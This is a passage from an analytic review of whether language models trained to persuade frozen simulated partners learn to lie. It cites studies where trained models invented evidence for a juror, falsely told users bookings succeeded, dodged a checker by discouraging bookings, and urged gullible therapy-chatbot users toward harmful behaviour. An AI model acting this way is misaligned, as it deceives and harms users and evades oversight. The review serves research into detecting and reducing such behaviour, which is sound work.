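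The experiments also show how people respond to a reminder of the sender's motive. In two further sessions of the supplier game, suppliers had to work out their own earnings from a high and a low level of promotion before reporting, and retailers knew this. Suppliers' average exaggeration rose from 11.8 to 16.6. Retailers relied on the reports slightly less, but the change was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Like the receivers in the other experiments, they had known the sender's incentives from the start, which should have made them more suspicious. A simulated customer may not know those incentives unless its prompt includes them.

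### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison of simulated users with people. It uses τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark on which Zeng and colleagues tested their agents. The tasks concern flight bookings and retail orders, and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 language models in that role across the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

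The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest one. This gap is close to the one Phan and colleagues found with a different agent and different tasks.

Differences in the conversations may explain this. Simulated customers tended to supply all the relevant details at once, whereas people revealed them gradually. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people, and wrote a short reply in 1 per cent, compared with 29 per cent. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent ("This is ridiculous"), while models often offered another piece of information instead. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode".

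Four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour made the agent's task harder than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. One model, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate for the agent is therefore not evidence that the simulated user is suitably sceptical.

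Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a real customer by prompting it with a persona based on what they had learned about real customers. Over 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator in the main study scored 76.0, and different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Adding "be suspicious" to a simulated customer's prompt could likewise change more than its suspicion.

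### Why cooperation is not credulity

These measurements cover how cooperative the simulated customers are, including the details, patience and politeness they bring to the conversation, but not whether they would believe a lie. If an agent falsely says that no refund is possible, a polite traveller who gave a booking number at once may still ask to see the rule, while an angry one may shout at the agent and accept the claim.

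A seller's success rate alone does not show how much lying increases its reward. Suppose an agreeable shopper buys 90 per cent of the time after "good" and 85 per cent of the time after "bad", because it likes to end conversations pleasantly. The seller will do very well with this shopper, but lying about a bad product raises the chance of a sale by only 5 percentage points. A rude shopper who buys 60 per cent of the time after "good" and never after "bad" buys less often, but the same lie raises the chance of a sale by 60 points.

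Cooperation may still help a liar indirectly. A customer who says at the start that the jacket has to be waterproof tells the seller which lie to choose. A customer who doesn't challenge a false statement may also go on to act on it, which has the same effect as believing it, or may simply decline to buy. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change only the claim and see whether the customer's decision changes.

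Zhou and colleagues' ratings bear a little more directly on credulity. After each conversation, the human customers rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on how human it seemed (by 1.11 points on a short scale) and on willingness to use it again (by 0.83 points). But it rated the agent slightly lower (by 0.15 points) on whether it had completed the task, the question that depends most on whether the rater accepts the agent's account of what it had done.

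That small difference is weak evidence of suspicion, since GPT-5.1 may just apply stricter standards. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. They judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the check's strictness, since an agent can resolve a problem in a way that the benchmark's designers did not foresee. Some people may also have believed an agent that said it had made a change when it had not made it correctly, but the study does not separate these cases.

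### What models do with a partner's claims

There is much less direct evidence about models as receivers than about people. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some games, the two players exchanged one-sentence messages before each of the ten rounds. Players were told that the messages were not binding and that they should interpret each other's statements cautiously.

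The messages affected play despite this warning. Lore and Heydari measured how far the average cooperation rate in each round deviated from a smooth curve. For Qwen 2.5 7B in the version without a story, the typical deviation fell from 0.37 without messages to 0.06 with them. It fell at least somewhat in all but a few combinations of model and story.

This shows that cheap talk changes how small models play, but not that they believe it. A player might play more steadily just because it follows the plan it has announced, even if it ignores the other player's message. The messages were also about intentions in a game whose payoffs both players knew, not about a private fact that one of them could misreport. The comparison was between games with and without messages, so it does not show how much the warning itself reduced trust.

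Piche and colleagues' GPT-OSS-120B comes closest to a level-0 receiver. It had information that the other player wanted coins too, yet it accepted a claim about rock, paper and scissors that contradicted its general knowledge. Most of Cai and Wang's students were warier about a number they had no way to check. However, the model's acceptance of one kind of claim in one game may not reflect belief, and it does not give a slope to compare with the students' 0.48.

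It also matters that GPT-OSS-120B was set to reason only briefly. With longer reasoning, it might have compared the claim with the rules and rejected it, or it might have thought at length about how to divide the coins while still taking the other player's account for granted. Greater ability alone is not a reliable guide to how readily a model believes what it is told. Outside the GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no dependable link between a model's general capability and how faithfully it simulated a user. That result concerns realism, however, and a more capable model could be less realistic because it is harder to deceive.

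The simulated customers in τ-bench cannot yet be placed on the scale. They are easier to serve than people, but their g and b are unknown, and Zhou and colleagues' ratings hint that at least one model is no readier than people to accept that a task is complete. A partner that faithfully imitated Cai and Wang's receivers would sit near the middle of the scale, well short of level 0, but a sender would still earn more than twice as much by exaggerating to it as by telling it the truth.

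## Whether a sceptical or inconsistent partner removes the reward for lying

Cai and Wang's receivers were partly sceptical, and a sender still did best by exaggerating to them. Whether a more sceptical frozen partner would remove the reward for exaggerating depends on the form its scepticism takes. The partner can start out thinking the claim is unlikely, discount what it hears from a speaker with a stake in the outcome, or check the claim, but only checking makes its answer depend on whether the claim is true.

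### Low belief, discounting and checking

Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, here the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × strength of the claim

The strength of a claim is how many times more likely the buyer thinks the seller is to make it about a good product than about a bad one. A buyer who starts with a low belief that the product is good has low odds before the claim. A buyer who discounts the seller's words gives them a strength close to 1. Neither number depends on the product's actual quality, so the buyer responds to a false claim the same way as to a true one in the same words.

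A low starting belief can make a bold lie more valuable. Suppose a modest claim has a strength of 10, a bold one has a strength of 100, and the seller's reward is the rise in the buyer's belief. A buyer who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.91 after the modest claim and 0.99 after the bold one, so boldness adds 0.08. A buyer who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.53 or 0.92, so boldness adds 0.39, nearly five times as much. If the facts support only the modest claim, the more doubtful buyer offers a much larger reward for inventing the rest. (A buyer who starts at one in a million hardly moves after either claim.)

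Discounting the seller's claims reduces the reward for lying but does not remove it as long as the buyer is still more likely to purchase after "good" than after "bad". A buyer who ignores vague praise but accepts specific details gives the seller a reason to make up details.

To check a seller's claim, a buyer needs another source of information, such as a document, a test or general knowledge, and has to use it. Piche and colleagues' frozen partner presumably had the general knowledge that rock beats scissors, yet it accepted the opposite claim.

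### How much checking is enough

Suppose the buyer catches a lie with probability q and believes it otherwise. A caught lie makes no sale and also costs the seller c. Admitting that a product is bad earns 0, while lying about it earns

(1 − q) − qc

on average. This is positive when q is below 1/(1 + c). If c is 1, as much as a sale is worth, the buyer has to catch at least half of all lies to make them unprofitable. If c is 9, one in ten is enough.

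With no penalty for lying, the seller gains on average from a lie unless the buyer is certain to catch it. The seller loses nothing when caught, because honesty would not have sold the product either. If the buyer catches 95 per cent of lies, the seller still gains an average of 0.05 per lie.

Such a small gain may not change the model much if training also penalises drift from the starting model. In the earlier example, with β at 0.1, the share of bad products the model lied about rose from 1 to 99.6 per cent. If the buyer catches 95 per cent of the lies, that share rises only to about 1.6 per cent.

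The buyer can check less if she often buys even after "bad". If she buys with probability g after an uncaught "good" and b after "bad", the seller gains by lying only when q is below (g − b)/(g + c). Even with no penalty, the agreeable shopper of the previous section, who buys 90 per cent of the time after "good" and 85 per cent after "bad", removes that gain by catching 6 per cent of lies. The rude shopper, who never buys after "bad", would have to catch all of them.

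Checking also has to separate lies from true claims. Suppose the buyer rejects 70 per cent of "good" claims and penalises the seller for each rejection, regardless of the product's quality. A true "good" then earns the same as a false one, so a penalty large enough to stop the lies also stops the seller from recommending good products. This buyer is discounting, but a developer who counted only the lies it rejected would think it was good at detecting them.

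A frozen buyer can itself penalise lying if the conversation covers several sales. Suppose it considers ten products in turn, catches a fifth of lies, and refuses everything after it catches one. Lying then benefits the seller only if it expects fewer than four further sales. Working backwards from the last product shows that the seller does best by admitting any bad product among the first three and lying about any bad one among the last seven. It expects 4.3 more sales with seven products still to come, but only 3.9 with six.

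### A prosecutor and a stubborn juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained senders against a receiver that was hard to convince. They used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The sender played the prosecutor and had a list of the evidence and three turns to persuade the receiver, a juror who stated a probability of guilt after each turn. The main senders were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a frozen Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

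The neutral juror started at 0.5 and the stubborn one at 0.1. The stubborn juror had instructions to update reluctantly, demand decisive and corroborated evidence, and discount vague or rhetorical arguments.

The senders still learned to persuade the stubborn juror. Over 100 training steps, the average rise in its belief in guilt grew from 0.49 to 0.86 with the smaller sender and from 0.37 to 0.86 with the larger one, so the trained senders left it about 96 per cent sure.

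Training also made the senders invent evidence. By the end, the smaller model presented false information in 73 per cent of games with the neutral juror and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The senders also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained in: a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and a nutritionist advising a patient.

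Low starting beliefs would produce this pattern, because there is more to gain from a bold invention when the juror starts at 0.1. But the stubborn juror also had a higher standard of proof, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The juror could not check claims against the evidence, because only the prosecutor had the list and the juror saw only a summary of the case and the arguments. Wei and colleagues also told the juror that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that whatever evidence it revealed "is always true". The juror doubted the defendant's guilt and the force of weak arguments, but it was instructed to accept the stated facts. The experiment therefore tests a doubtful receiver who trusts the speaker's facts, not one who suspects the speaker of lying. It also provides little evidence of how trusting Qwen3.5 would be without the instruction.

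In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and explained that it had neither an eyewitness to the theft nor a confession. This showed the sender what to fabricate. The sender's reasoning before its next turn identified the same gap, and it then presented a handwritten confession from one defendant and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the juror could have recognised the video as false from general knowledge alone, because surveillance video did not exist at the time of any of these trials.

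True evidence could also persuade this juror. In the same case, a sender trained with a penalty for misconduct went over the real evidence, including the discovery of the clothes under a bed, without using an invented confession. The juror moved to 0.35 and then to 0.82, enough to convict.

### Which tactics moved the juror

Wei and colleagues examined how 42 persuasion strategies related to the stubborn juror's belief. They classed 31 as aligned, such as logical argument, and 11 as misaligned, such as threats and false information. They collected 8,800 conversations from the two main senders under different instructions, then correlated each strategy with the juror's final belief, controlling for how easy each case was to prove and how persuasive each combination of sender and instructions was.

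Three misaligned strategies had some of the strongest positive correlations: false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, and "belief coercion", which means dictating the probability or verdict the juror should reach. Training had increased these three the most. Several aligned strategies also had positive correlations, including logical appeal and anchoring, which uses an early piece of information as a reference point.

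So the reward favoured whatever raised the juror's belief, whether or not it was honest, and the senders could apparently invent claims more easily than they could produce better arguments. The correlations don't show that each strategy caused the rise in belief, since a sender may use several at once.

The success of belief coercion is also consistent with the quirk argument. A prosecutor who declares that the probability of guilt is now over 90 per cent gives the juror no new fact. The juror may raise its estimate because it accepts the prosecutor's assessment, or because a model asked for a number tends to repeat one it has just read.

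### Fabrications the sender did not recognise

A sender may invent evidence without recognising it. To test this, Wei and colleagues extracted fabricated claims from senders at three stages of training and asked the senders whether each claim was a true fact about the case. They asked either outside the game, with the evidence visible, or in the middle of the prosecutor's argument.

The senders accepted some of the fabrications as true, more often when playing the prosecutor. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but the later models were worse at recognising any given set. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was deception and some was *hallucination*, in which the model treats its own invention as fact.

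Both count as lies in Sobel's sense because the claims are false in the state the sender observed, and both earned the same reward. Training can therefore produce the false statements of a level-1 sender in a model that does not represent them as false.

After extra training in recognising fabrications, the senders identified them almost perfectly but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Detailed instructions and honest example conversations reduced misconduct at first, but the effect faded as training for belief continued. In one game, the sender presented a letter that was not in the evidence just after writing in its reasoning that it would make no false claims.

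### Adding an auditor that can check

The most effective remedy was an auditor outside the conversation that read each argument. The sender lost 0.3 from its reward for every kind of misaligned strategy the auditor found. The number of misaligned strategies per game fell by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger one. Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, increased the reductions to 72 and 61 per cent.

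The auditor was the same Qwen3.5 model that played the juror. Invented evidence could persuade it as a juror, but as an auditor it could identify the inventions because Wei and colleagues gave it the evidence list and told it to look for them. It was still unreliable when they simply asked it to find fabrications, so they had to make it match the argument to the numbered evidence and sort the remaining claims into categories. Human reviewers of 30 games agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts it reached this way across the misaligned strategies.

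The penalty had limits. Without honest examples, the rise in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter over training, so the senders gained much less persuasive power than they otherwise would have. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of fact did. The penalty also applied only once per kind of strategy, so a sender that had invented one piece of evidence could invent another without further penalty.

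### A partner that answers inconsistently

A partner that believes a lie only some of the time still rewards lying. If it gives varying answers to exactly the same message, the learner earns the average reward, so a lie that works half the time is worth 0.5. The randomness slows learning but doesn't change which strategy is best.

If the partner's answers vary with the wording, however, the sender can keep whichever wording works best, so it faces the partner's most trusting response rather than its average one. Suppose a seller has nine ways of saying that a bad product is good, and the buyer's acceptance rate for each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average acceptance rate is 0.5, but the expected value of the highest of n such rates is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine wordings.

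The same selection weakens checking. If the chance of catching a lie varies in this way, the least detectable of the nine wordings has an expected detection rate of only 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a lie in that wording earns 0.8 on average, and the penalty would have to be 9 to deter it. A developer who measured only the average detection rate of 0.5 would badly underestimate the penalty required, because at that rate a penalty of 1 makes lying break even.

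A buyer who rejects one version of a claim will probably reject close paraphrases too, so real wordings are not independent draws. Nine similar sentences may offer little more choice than one. But a learner tries far more than nine wordings over thousands of conversations.

Honest sellers also benefit from choosing their wording. If the buyer's response to honest admissions varies as widely as its response to lies, the best of nine admissions also sells 90 per cent of the time on average. The best message overall is then equally likely to be honest or false. An inconsistent partner systematically rewards lying only if its most favourable response to a lie tends to be better than its most favourable response to the truth.

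### Audiences with a few believers

A developer could instead train the model with many partners, most of them sceptical. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies a similar situation, in which one sender addresses an audience that includes some believers. The paper applies this to financial analysts, whose recommendations some investors take literally while others allow for the analyst's bias.

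Suppose each receiver wants an action equal to the state x, and the sender wants the average action to be b higher. A share s of the receivers believe the message m. The rest know how much the sender exaggerates, subtract it and choose x. The average action is then (1 − s)x + sm, and it equals the sender's target when

m = x + b/s

If b is 1, the sender exaggerates by 2 when half the receivers are believers and by 10 when only a tenth are. In the second case, the believers' actions are 10 too high and the others act correctly, so the average action is 1 too high, exactly as the sender wants. The sender therefore exaggerates more when there are fewer believers, which does more harm to each of them.

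The believers also keep the sender exaggerating. If we freeze this audience, the sophisticated members keep subtracting 10, and the sender's only best response is still to exaggerate by exactly 10. In Wolitzky's shop, by contrast, nobody took the words literally, so the salesperson neither gained nor lost by changing them.

The formula assumes that the scale has no upper limit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) shows that with a limit, senders with low states still reveal them through inflated messages, but those with high states run out of room to exaggerate and all claim the maximum. The paper also shows that a share s of believers works like a direct penalty for misreporting with weight s/(1 − s). The weight is 1 when half the audience believes and about 0.02 when 2 per cent do. As it approaches zero, exaggeration becomes extreme and many different states lead to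 the same claim.

Naive receivers can make communication more informative for everyone else. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find in *Naive audience and communication bias* that when the receiver may be naive, messages convey more precise information than they would to a fully strategic receiver, although the resulting action is biased. Kartik and colleagues argue that rules separating analysts from a firm's investment bankers would protect naive investors but would not affect sophisticated ones, because they already discount the exaggeration.

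In these models, the sender cannot tell who the believers are. The same is true of a seller with some customers who believe every claim and others, the sceptics, who recognise every lie and impose a penalty of c. The share of sceptics plays the same role as q, the chance that a single buyer catches the lie. If 98 per cent of customers are sceptics, a penalty of just over 0.02 makes lying unprofitable.

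That protection disappears if the seller can recognise the believers. Suppose 2 per cent of customers are believers, and a cue appears in 90 per cent of them but only 1 per cent of sceptics. About 65 per cent of customers with the cue are believers, so the seller gains by lying to customers with the cue unless the penalty exceeds 1.8.

### Singling out the users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that training can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, the user was another copy of the same model, which scored the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. Each training round used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth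 as examples to avoid.

One setting rewarded plain lies. The assistant tried to book a flight, hotel, event or restaurant for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The user had no way to check this before giving the rating.

Williams and colleagues then added GPT-4o-mini as a checker. It had access to the error and removed conversations it classified as harmful from the training examples. This could stop the assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the assistant learned to avoid reporting the error by talking users out of booking, which the checker was less likely to catch. For example, it suggested that a user worried about reading subtitles at a film festival try a shorter film before buying a pass.

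The targeting experiments used a different setting, in which users discussed problems such as anger, gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. Only "gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Before each conversation, the chatbot saw a profile of the user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

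When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest properly. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and family, presented in two versions that differ only in a few character traits. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of the independent version's anger, but it told the gullible version to shout more often and with more passion.

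Further experiments, with half the users gameable, tested how obvious the cue had to be. The chatbot learned to target the gameable ones even when the only difference in users' profiles was a preference for red or blue. It could also use differences in their opening messages, though when these were subtle it struggled after one message and did better with two. In the hardest version, users started out identical, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by their replies. In the two-message versions with subtle or no initial differences, 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users became harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

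Cues this weak may not be enough for the chatbot to target gameable users when they are rare. If the same rates of 75 and 20 per cent held in a population with 2 per cent gameable users, only about 7 per cent of the harmful conversations would be with them. The chatbot would lose ratings in the other 93 per cent, and training would push it to be more careful. Williams and colleagues also expect the figures to depend on the share of gameable users. Their result at 2 per cent came from profiles that explicitly stated the relevant traits.

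The experiment is also better evidence about targeting than about credulity. The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible, but their ratings consistently rewarded the chatbot for approving of what they already wanted to do, so it did not need to make them believe anything false. The booking assistant did lie, but Williams and colleagues did not test it with a mixture of trusting and suspicious customers. Together, the two results make it plausible that a model would learn to lie selectively, although neither is direct evidence of this.

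Adapting to the individual can also raise a persuader's reward without any lying. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained an agent to seek charitable donations from simulated users. Its reward was higher when it received an estimate of the user's personality, updated at every turn. The agent chose among 27 types of appeal and drew its sentences mainly from real conversations, so the gain came from choosing suitable appeals.

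A developer who adds sceptical partners to the training mixture may therefore get a model that is honest with sceptics and lies to anyone who resembles a believer. Average scores could hide this. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored about the same as it had before training.

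## How to tell a believed lie from an exploited quirk

When a seller calls a bad product good and the frozen buyer purchases it, the transcript does not show whether the buyer believed the claim or responded to something else in the message. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one part of the exchange and keeping the rest the same.

If the buyer believed the claim, it should buy less often when the seller says the opposite in nearly the same words. It should also buy less often after learning that the seller earns a commission on every sale, because the claim is then weaker evidence. The same lie should work on other trusting receivers, including people.

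If the buyer responded to a quirk, reversing the claim should not change its response as long as the wording that triggers the quirk remains. Learning about the commission should not change it either, and the tactic should fail with a network that lacks the quirk.

On the view that a frozen partner can be at any level, reversing the claim may even help the seller, because an Inverter buys *more* often when "good" changes to "bad". This view also predicts that retraining the seller against a partner with a different rule can change whether it lies. Scepticism alone may not stop the lying, as Wei and colleagues showed with their stubborn juror.

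### Separating the claim from the wording

Suppose a product is bad and a buyer purchases it with probability 0.2 by default. The claim that it is "good" adds 0.5, and the phrase "take your time" adds 0.3. An experimenter can send this buyer four messages:

| Message about the bad product | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lie | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The seller learns to send the lie with the phrase, which always makes the sale. Comparing only this message with the plain truth shows a gain of 0.8, but not how much comes from the lie and how much from the phrase. Testing the lie alone and the truth with the phrase separates the two effects. The lie adds 0.5 with or without the phrase, and the phrase adds 0.3 to either the truth or the lie.

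If the trained seller meets a second buyer who ignores the phrase but is otherwise the same, its message makes a sale 70 per cent of the time instead of 100. The phrase accounts for the lost 30 percentage points, and the lie accounts for the 50 points that remain above the honest rate. The tactic transferred only in part because the seller had learned to exploit both trust and a quirk.

The two effects may not simply add. Another buyer might purchase every time after the lie with the phrase but only 20 per cent of the time after each of the other three messages, perhaps because an unhurried seller seems more trustworthy. Removing the phrase would eliminate the whole gain, which looks like a quirk, but so would replacing the lie with the truth. Here the phrase works by making the lie believable, and seeing this requires testing all four messages.

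The same design could help explain why Piche and colleagues' frozen partner gave up coins to a player who claimed that scissors beat rock. The experimenter would vary independently whether the message includes the false rule and whether it includes a bare assertion that the player values the coins more. If the assertion alone won as many coins, the false rule was unnecessary. The partner might still have believed the assertion. The experimenter should also ask the partner separately which hand wins, to test whether it believes the false rule.

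### Simulated shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain*

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The audience was a frozen GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters with short biographies. (One example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

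In the sales task, the model received the description of an electronics product sold on Amazon and wrote two pitches for it, with instructions to stay true to the description. Each character read both pitches, wrote down its thoughts and then had to choose one of the two to buy.

El and Zou compared two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate the pitch that most characters preferred and the reasoning the model wrote before it. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict the characters' thoughts about the pitches. The trained model then competed with its original version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches for misrepresentation.

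According to the abstract, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training runs of the Llama model. The sales figure also means that the trained model's share of choices was 6.3 percentage points above an even split.

| Model and training method | Choices won against the original | Pitches flagged before training | Pitches flagged after training |
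|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Sales and deception can rise together without the deception causing the sales. For example, training might have made the pitches more detailed. If shoppers like detail, sales would rise, and the model would also make more false claims because it has more details to get wrong.

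Misrepresentation and success with the audience did not always rise together in these runs. Rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's flagged pitches by more than half but brought almost no extra sales. In the social media task, text feedback won Llama more approval while its posts with invented figures became 29 per cent less common.

The flagged pitches are also too rare to explain most of Llama's gain. A pitch that wins every choice is 50 points above an even split. If every flagged pitch in the text-feedback run won every choice, they would add 2.60 per cent of 50 points, or 1.3 points, to the model's overall share. Llama actually gained 5.93 points, so at least 4.6 of them came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag.

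Some of those pitches may still have been misleading. In a comparison with human labels, GPT-4o missed two of ten misleading sales pitches. If it missed a fifth overall, the ceiling would rise to only about 1.6 points, but mild exaggeration may not count as misrepresentation. In El and Zou's example of a watch case, the original model did not mention the material, rejection fine-tuning produced "high-quality materials", and text feedback produced "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description never mentions silicone.

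The 14.0 per cent rise is uncertain. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54 per cent of them both before and after training. The whole increase came from the other check, in which the share rose from 1.76 to 2.73 per cent.

The general pattern gets more support from a second audience, which El and Zou described by age, sex, education, location and income instead of with biographies. All four sales runs again produced more flagged pitches, and this time all four had clear sales gains of 4.0 to 8.8 points. But the run with by far the largest increase in flagged pitches, from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent, had only the third-largest sales gain.

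El and Zou also tested the Llama model trained with text feedback on people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between its pitches and the original model's, covering 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitches 56.2 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated shoppers. A quirk of GPT-4o-mini is therefore unlikely to explain the gain. But the test provides little evidence about deception, because El and Zou did not compare honest pitches with misleading ones. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, GPT-4o would flag only one or two of the 49 trained pitches.

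A direct test is to remove the false claim from the trained model's misleading pitches, keeping their length and tone, and add the same claim to the original model's pitches. New shoppers would then choose between the versions. Another is to remove misleading pitches from the training examples and see how much of the sales gain remains.

Cutting "silicone" also makes the pitch less specific, so the experimenter should include a version with an equally specific true detail. If the true and false details sell equally well, shoppers may have believed both. The lie would then have had no advantage over that true detail, though it might still have worked much better than saying nothing.

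### False claims and persuasion in people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind. Language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and the researchers had 466,769 of the models' claims fact-checked. The models persuaded more when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 percentage points per additional claim.

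Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In one method, a second model trained to predict opinion change picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

To find out whether the inaccuracy caused the persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a version told to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not make a model more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims.

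They do not show that people disbelieved the false claims. Both versions of the model made many claims, and their accuracy differed only slightly. Political issues also usually give a persuader plenty of facts to use. In the one-shot sale of a bad product, telling the truth about its quality loses the sale, so the seller has much more to gain from a believed lie.

A model that sets out to deceive can lie more without succeeding more. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that explicitly allowing GPT-5 to deceive in a simulated bidding contest raised its measured deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not improve its win rate. The experiment changed the model's instructions rather than its training, so it does not show which lies a reward would have selected.

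### What success with another model shows

In a *cross-partner test*, a model is tested with partners it did not train with. Cheng and You (*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama sender to change the opinions of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama receiver, then tested the sender with two other receivers. The table gives the average shift on a seven-point scale after three rounds, for one of their two training algorithms.

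| Receiver | Untrained sender | Trained sender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the training partner | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The trained sender moved Mistral more than four times as far as it moved its training partner, but the untrained sender had already moved Mistral a long way. Training added 0.33 points with Mistral, 0.17 with the training partner and 0.06 with Qwen. A cross-partner test therefore needs the untrained sender as a baseline for each receiver.

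Cheng and You conclude that the sender did not learn purely to exploit its training partner's architecture. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a 30-billion-parameter buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller not used in its training, the buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, up from −0.27 before training.

These results are evidence against a quirk that only the training partner has, but they do not show that the new partners believed lies. Honest bargaining skill and better true arguments would also transfer to new partners, as would a quirk that several networks share because they learned from similar data.

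Successful transfer to a second network is stronger evidence of belief when the two networks are less likely to share quirks. Suppose an experimenter has ruled out honest skill, considers belief and a quirk equally likely, and expects a believed lie to work on the second network 80 per cent of the time. If that network had very different training data, a quirk might carry over 10 per cent of the time, and a successful transfer would raise the probability of belief from 50 to 89 per cent. If the training data were similar, a quirk might carry over 60 per cent of the time, and a successful transfer would raise the probability only to 57 per cent.

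Some tests use partners that are more alike than two separately trained networks would be. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested a trained seller with a "diverse" pool of buyers, but all were snapshots from the same training run, taken after 50, 60 and 70 iterations. The seller had trained with the snapshot from iteration 60, and the other two probably shared many of its quirks.

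Models from different developers can also respond in the same way. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a popularity cue such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy on a shopping task by 18.5 to 24.5 per cent in every model. The models may have believed the sales figure and treated popularity as a sign of quality, or they may have responded only to the pattern of words. Agreement between models cannot show which explanation is right, but replacing the cue with "Sold fewer than 50 units" might.

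Other weaknesses varied more from model to model. When reviewing academic papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was most susceptible to inserted instructions, while GPT-4o was influenced more by the order of the options. This is slight evidence that networks share fewer of the regularities that are unrelated to a claim's content.

A useful control is an argument with almost no content. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), trivial arguments persuaded simulated people whose responses came directly from a language model, but not those built around an explicit probabilistic model of belief. If a trained persuader does no better than trivial arguments with a new partner, its success there doesn't show whether the partner believed its claims.

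### What failure with people shows

A lie that the training partner believed may fail with people because they are less trusting, which can make it look like an exploited quirk. People are also less cooperative than the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues studied, and a person who questions the seller has more chances to notice a lie.

Suppose in the example that a believed lie works on people half the time and an exploited quirk works 5 per cent of the time. Success with people would raise the probability that the tactic is a believed lie from 50 to 91 per cent, while failure would lower it only to 34 per cent, so the test is much more informative when the tactic works.

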